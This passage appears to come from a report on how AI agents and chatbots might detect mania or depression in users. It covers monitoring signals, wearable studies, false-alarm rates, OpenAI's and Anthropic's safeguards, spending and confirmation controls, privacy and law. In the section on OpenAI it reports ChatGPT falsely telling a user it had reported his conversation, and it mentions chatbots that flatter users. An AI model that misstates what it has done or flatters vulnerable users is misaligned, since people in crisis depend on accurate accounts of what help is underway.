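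Most excited users are not ill, so most cautious replies will go to people who don't need them. Too much caution can also harm users who are well or recovering from depression. The agent's response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving out a few exclamation marks does a healthy user almost no harm, and a question about sleep takes a few seconds to answer. Delaying an action overnight may lose the user a sale, so the agent needs stronger reasons for it, such as several nights of little sleep combined with a payment the user cannot afford to lose. Excitement alone does not justify a delay, so if a founder has slept normally and her business partner has approved the budget, the agent should publish the site and congratulate her.

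## How developers can detect risk and respond to it

Few users in a mood episode will tell an agent about a warning sign as clear as having slept a total of eight hours since Monday. To help the others, developers have to decide which signals to look at, how much to trust them, and what to do when they suspect an episode, given that most of these suspicions will be wrong.

### Signals a product can see

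Companies already record many of the possible signals for billing or debugging.

| Signal | Possible sign of mania or hypomania | Possible sign of depression | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user says | Little sleep without tiredness, a sudden mission, stopping medication | Hopelessness, guilt, wanting to disappear | Fiction, jokes, questions about someone else |
| Night-time use | Prompts through most of the night, several nights running | Returning to the same worry at four every morning | Shift work, a new baby, travel |
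| Session length | Many hours without a break | Hours spent on one failure | A deadline |
| Message rate | Rapid messages that keep changing the subject | Fewer, shorter, slower messages | Dictation, pasted text |
| Spending | A sudden jump in computing charges or purchases | Little change | A product launch |
| Projects | Many started in a week and dropped for the next | Old projects left untouched | Prototyping, a new job |

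These entries are inferences from the symptoms of each state, and nobody seems to have tested them on AI agent logs. What the user says is the most specific signal, but hypomanic users and people who are coding may say very little about themselves.

The other signals mean little until the developer compares them with the person's own baseline. Prompts at 4 a.m. are normal for a baker who is at work then, but more worrying from someone who has logged off by 10 p.m. every night for a year, especially if their spending has tripled in the same week. The developer should count only prompts the user typed, not the agent's activity. Even then, a night without prompts may only mean that the user has switched to another product.

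### What phones and wearables can detect

Researchers have studied similar signals in people with bipolar disorder for over a decade. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies that collected data from phones, wearables and other sensors without asking patients to fill anything in. Depressed patients moved around less, had less contact with other people, and slept later or more irregularly. Manic and hypomanic patients were more active, slept less or earlier, and communicated more.

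Some of the prediction results are impressive. Lim and colleagues (2024) tracked 111 patients with Fitbit wristbands and used only the timing of their sleep to predict whether they would be in a mood episode the next day. The usual score for such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen day with an episode than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A review by Kutcher and colleagues reports that the model scored 0.98 for mania, 0.95 for hypomania and 0.80 for depression. Elsewhere the review gives a range of 0.925 to 0.985 for all three, so the figure for depression is uncertain.

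The times of a user's prompts give developers a rough idea of when that person is awake. In Lim and colleagues' study, a shift towards earlier sleep and waking predicted mania, while a shift towards later hours predicted depression. A prompt at 4 a.m. could come from someone who has just got up or someone who has not gone to bed, so the longest gap between prompts in each 24 hours would be more informative than the hour of any single prompt.

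Predicting whether someone will be in an episode the next day is also much easier than predicting an episode early enough to be useful. Episodes last for days or weeks, so a model can do well largely by recognising one that has already begun. When researchers from the same group tried to predict depressive episodes a week ahead, their model scored below 0.6, only a little better than guessing. In a more hopeful result, *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* reports that its algorithm flagged unusual activity about 16 days before hypomania and 11 days before depression. Such early warnings are useful only if the algorithm rarely flags changes in activity that have other causes, such as a holiday or a cold.

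Typing and messaging are closer to what an AI company can observe, but the findings on them conflict. One study linked mania to less use of the backspace key, while another found higher mania ratings among people who used it most. In a study of 13 outpatients, manic symptoms rose with the number of texts sent, but none of the measures of social contact in a later study distinguished manic episodes from periods of health. Slow typing seems to accompany depression, but a user could equally be typing slowly because they are working on a hard problem.

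Of the 57 studies, 34 had 50 or fewer participants, and few research teams tested their models on a new group of patients. The teams also rarely dealt with missing data, although the gaps may be informative, since a patient who feels wonderful may take off the wristband.

### Whether monitoring helps patients

Trials have mostly failed to show a benefit from detecting episodes early, even though early detection should allow earlier treatment. The best-known of these began in Denmark with a project called MONARCA. Patients used a phone every day to record their mood, sleep, medication, irritability and personal early warning signs. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted anyone who seemed to be getting worse, which is a far better response than most AI companies could offer.

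Two trials of a smartphone-based monitoring system, the first with 78 people and the second with 129, found no significant reduction in symptoms, according to *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications*. *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitored patients in the first trial had fewer manic symptoms but more sustained depressive ones. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, the system's developers summarise these two trials and a third. They report that, overall, patients had a better quality of life, felt less stressed and used more lithium, but were no less depressed or manic.

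*Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) pooled these and other randomised trials. Monitoring reduced manic symptoms by 0.16 standard deviations, assuming the paper left out a minus sign by mistake, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.01). Monitoring made no clear difference to bipolar depression, and there was too little evidence to judge its effect on relapse. Some patients say that recording their mood every day makes them feel worse, but the trials found no such harm on average.

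A newer system combines a wristband with weekly questionnaires. In *Challenges of validated decision support solutions in bipolar disorder*, Bakstein, Schneider and Kolenic (2026) trained a model on data from a study of 369 patients and tested it in a follow-up study. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of episodes it detected and the share of healthy periods it correctly identified, was 78% for depression and 80% for mania. Patients also received feedback and education through an app. Symptoms, hospital admissions and quality of life did not improve. Newly enrolled patients reported less disability, but patients who had already used a monitoring system did not. Bakstein works for and owns shares in the company that makes the app, which makes the negative results more convincing than the positive one.

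These trials give good reason to doubt that an alert alone will help much. The Danish patients were already attending specialist clinics, so an alert may have added little to their care. Training patients to act on their early warning signs did delay manic relapse in Perry and colleagues' trial. Unlike a wristband, an AI agent that is contributing to the problem can stop within seconds, by writing more calmly or by holding a payment. None of the monitoring trials tested this kind of response.

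### Why most alarms would be false

Even when a detector is very accurate, most of the users it flags will be false alarms if it screens everyone for a rare condition. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, and that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, 700 show these signs, and the detector flags 630 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,300, or 9,993 people. Its precision, the share of flagged users who really show these signs, is 630 out of 10,623, or about 6%.

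If the developer ran the same detector only on users who have disclosed a bipolar diagnosis, and 5% of them were manic at the time, its precision would be about 83%. The table gives the results per million users, including results under two less favourable assumptions about accuracy.

| Users searched | Manic or psychotic | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
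| Everyone | 0.07% | 90% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Disclosed a diagnosis | 5% | 90% | 99% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Disclosed a diagnosis | 5% | 90% | 95% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Disclosed a diagnosis | 5% | 80% | 80% | 40,000 | 190,000 | 17% |

The lower rows may be more realistic. People with bipolar disorder still discuss mania, sleep and medication when they are well, so a detector that reads their messages will probably make more mistakes with them than with other users. The last row roughly matches Bakstein and colleagues' accuracy for mania, and they had data from wristbands and questionnaires.

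Screening users repeatedly produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged a random 1% of healthy users each week, it would flag about 41% of them at least once in a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, such as nurses, new parents and novelists, rather than a random sample.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more people who are ill. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. The detector in the first row would need a specificity of about 99.94% to reach even 50% precision among all users while still catching 90% of cases.

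### Matching the response to the evidence

At 6% precision, a developer wrongly flags about 16 healthy users for each ill one. That is acceptable if those users only get a slightly less excited reply, but not if the developer messages their families about their mental health.

| Response | Cost to a user who is well | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calmer, shorter replies without flattery | Almost none | One weak sign, such as a burst of excited messages at 2 a.m. |
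| A question about sleep, or a suggestion to stop | A few seconds and perhaps some irritation | Unusual hours for several nights |
| Routing to a more careful model | A change of tone, possibly worse help | A classifier's flag on the whole conversation |
| Holding an unusual payment or deletion overnight | A lost sale or a missed deadline | Very short sleep, in the user's own words, and a loss they could not recover |
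| Review by a person | A stranger reads private messages | Signs of serious danger |
| Contacting a friend or relative | Exposure of a possible illness, and perhaps a family row | Consent given in advance, the signs the user named, and a check by a person |

These thresholds are judgements, since nobody has compared the responses in a trial. Imminent danger to life is a separate case, in which a company may have to act without advance consent.

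An agent can use low-risk responses to gather evidence before it takes riskier ones. Suppose it asks all 10,623 flagged users how they have been sleeping, and 70% of those who are ill, but only 5% of the others, say that they feel rested after far less sleep than usual. Keeping only the users who say this leaves 441 who are ill and about 500 who are healthy, which raises precision from 6% to 47%. The actual percentages could be much less favourable, because manic users may lie or refuse to answer. But one tactful question might improve accuracy more than months of work on the classifier, and it lets users decide what to tell the agent.

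### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its safeguards, and journalists have added some less flattering details.

The first step is automatic detection by classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. Their usefulness depends on what the company has built them to detect. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators originally looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. To detect mania, a classifier would need to read the whole conversation, and preferably several days of conversations. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations,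 some conversations became concerning after the first turn and stayed that way, while others got worse gradually or recovered. A classifier that scored one message at a time could miss the ones that got worse gradually.

A router can also send a sensitive conversation to a different model. OpenAI redirects such conversations to models it considers safer. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, because a healthy user still gets an answer if the conversation is rerouted. Its success depends on how well the second model handles mania, and a sudden change of personality could alarm someone who already feels that others are interfering. A company that builds a coding agent on OpenAI's API would probably need its own router.

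Break reminders are simpler still, because they depend on session length and require no guess about illness. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, another part of the same investigation, reports that OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea after a study with MIT. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The company took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. There seems to be no published evidence that the reminders get manic users to stop earlier at night. Users can close a reminder in a second, and someone who feels no need for sleep has no obvious reason to follow it.

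Human reviewers also examine some conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews cases in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may inform the police if a threat is serious and imminent. When OpenAI published this policy in 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. The team would notice a manic user mainly if the user made threats, so the first response to the illness might be a ban or a visit from the police.

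Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team as "a tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up. Adding mania to its work would make this far worse. Across 800 million weekly users, the detector in the first row of the precision table would raise about 8.5 million alarms a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take almost 18,000 full-time staff. Human review is therefore feasible only after several less labor-intensive steps have removed nearly all the false alarms.

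A model must also tell the truth about this process. ChatGPT falsely assured Allan Brooks that it had reported his conversation. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed he was reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

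### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a way for adults to choose someone the company may alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

1. The user names one adult in the settings. That person gets an invitation and must accept it within a week.
2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
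4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

The design deals with two of the main problems with alerting anyone, because the user has agreed in advance and a person checks each case. But it covers self-harm and not mania, so someone in a mixed state who talks of suicide could trigger an alert, while someone who has not slept for days and is emptying a savings account could not.

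Extending ChatGPT's contact alerts to mania would take more than a new classifier. Users can remove their contact at any time, and ChatGPT warns them before it sends an alert. That warning may relieve a depressed person, but a manic person who sees his wife as an obstacle will probably remove her as his contact. A version for mania could borrow from advance plans by delaying the removal of a contact and including a list of the user's own warning signs. The contact would still need some idea of what to do, and an alert at 3 a.m. might start an argument that could agitate a manic person further.

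It is also uncertain how reliably such alerts arrive. OpenAI built Trusted Contact on its notifications for parents of teenagers, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found failures in those notifications. Alerts for adult users could work better, but a family should not assume that the user is well because no alert has arrived.

### How Anthropic's approach compares

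Anthropic's published measures leave more to the model's judgement. Anthropic instructs Claude, in the Claude app, to raise concerns openly when someone shows signs of mania, whereas much of OpenAI's system works outside the conversation. In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier that checks Claude conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner with sources of help. Like Trusted Contact, it was designed for suicide and self-harm. The published instructions give Claude no way to contact a friend or relative.

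If developers rely on the model itself, it can respond to a remark about sleep in its next sentence, without a label, a reviewer or a stored record. But the model then has to detect its own mistakes while continuing the conversation, whereas a separate classifier only has to assess the conversation. Sharma and colleagues' study showed that Anthropic can grade conversations on a large scale, and the company could add categories for lost sleep and reckless plans. The study graded past conversations, so a live system would need further work.

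### Controls for coding products

A coding product can protect manic users without guessing who is manic. The most damaging actions an agent can take are easy to detect in software because they involve a payment, a deletion, a publication or a message to another person.

Developers need to set two spending limits, one on the agent's computing charges and one on the money it spends on the user's behalf. Both should cover the whole account, since a user could get around a per-session limit by opening more sessions. Each limit could default to a multiple of the user's normal monthly spending, with a warning well before the user reaches it. Companies that sell fixed allowances could let unused tokens carry over, so users have one less reason to stay up using them.

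Pauses work best when the user loses nothing by stopping. At a stopping time the user has chosen, the agent could finish the current step, save everything, and queue new requests for the morning. It could also hold notifications about overnight jobs until then, so that a user who wakes at night doesn't find finished tasks waiting. For someone who rapidly starts new projects when unwell, an optional limit on parallel sessions may help more than a stopping time.

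Many agents ask for confirmation before they act, but a person who approves fifty harmless steps an hour will start approving them without reading. The product should ask only before actions that are hard to undo, and state the consequence plainly, such as "this deletes the customer database and its backups". Better still, it can make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted projects recoverable for thirty days, which would inconvenience healthy users very little.

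Stricter settings should be voluntary and chosen as part of an advance plan. An employer who pays for the account should not be able to see that an employee has chosen them.

A determined user can get round any of these controls, but developers could still measure how often the controls help. They could count how many held payments users still want to make after two nights, and ask people with bipolar disorder after an episode whether a delay helped them. If nearly everyone completes the payment and is glad they did, the hold is only a nuisance and the developer should remove it.

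### Privacy and discrimination

A company that infers mania from a user's logs creates a medical record about someone who never asked for a diagnosis. At 6% precision, 94 of every 100 such records would be wrong. The records could reach an employer through a work account, a spouse's lawyer through a court order, or anyone through a data breach.

Users may also not realise how many people can read their chats. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of readers in the hundreds. This work is separate from safety review, but that distinction is unlikely to matter to a user who has just described a manic episode.

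Protecting privacy conflicts with detecting illness well, because the most useful comparison is with the person's own baseline, which takes months of data to establish. Kutcher and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible. A developer could make the feature opt-in and keep only a few numbers a day, such as the longest gap between prompts. The product could store these on the user's device and delete them after a season. It doesn't need to keep a label like "possible mania" or let anyone use the data for advertising or training.

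The errors would also affect some groups more than others. Night workers and parents of small babies keep the hours that a detector would look for. A religious person who feels called to a task, or someone who writes with great intensity, may resemble a manic user in text. Signals can also differ between groups when the illness is the same. In one study that Kutcher and colleagues review, the volume and clarity of speech were associated with bipolar depression in men, but no speech feature was associated with it in women. A detector built on such signals could work well on average but fail for women. Developers should therefore measure false alarms and missed cases separately for different groups, and avoid penalties based on an inferred illness, such as slower service or a locked account.

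### What the law requires

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but neither mentions mania. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's law requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. This reminder would do little for a manic user who already knows he is talking to an AI and is delighted because he believes it sees him as a genius.

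Both laws define companion chatbots by their social or emotional role and exempt certain tools for business or technical work, so they probably don't cover most coding agents.

The EU has no specific rule on mania either, but two of its general laws could apply. The AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to disability, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Bipolar disorder can count as a disability, so a product that targeted manic users to make them spend more might break this rule. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot is a harder case, because it flatters everyone. The Act also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. An employer that used typing rhythm to judge its programmers' moods could violate this ban, but the ban probably doesn't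 cover an agent that responds to a written remark about sleep.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives extra protection to health information, which can include what a company infers. A developer who wanted to label European users as possibly manic would generally need their explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Users can give that consent while well, when they set up an advance plan. According to Constantin, Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data is responsible for telling them how it is handled, so a developer could not leave this to the contractors who read the chats.
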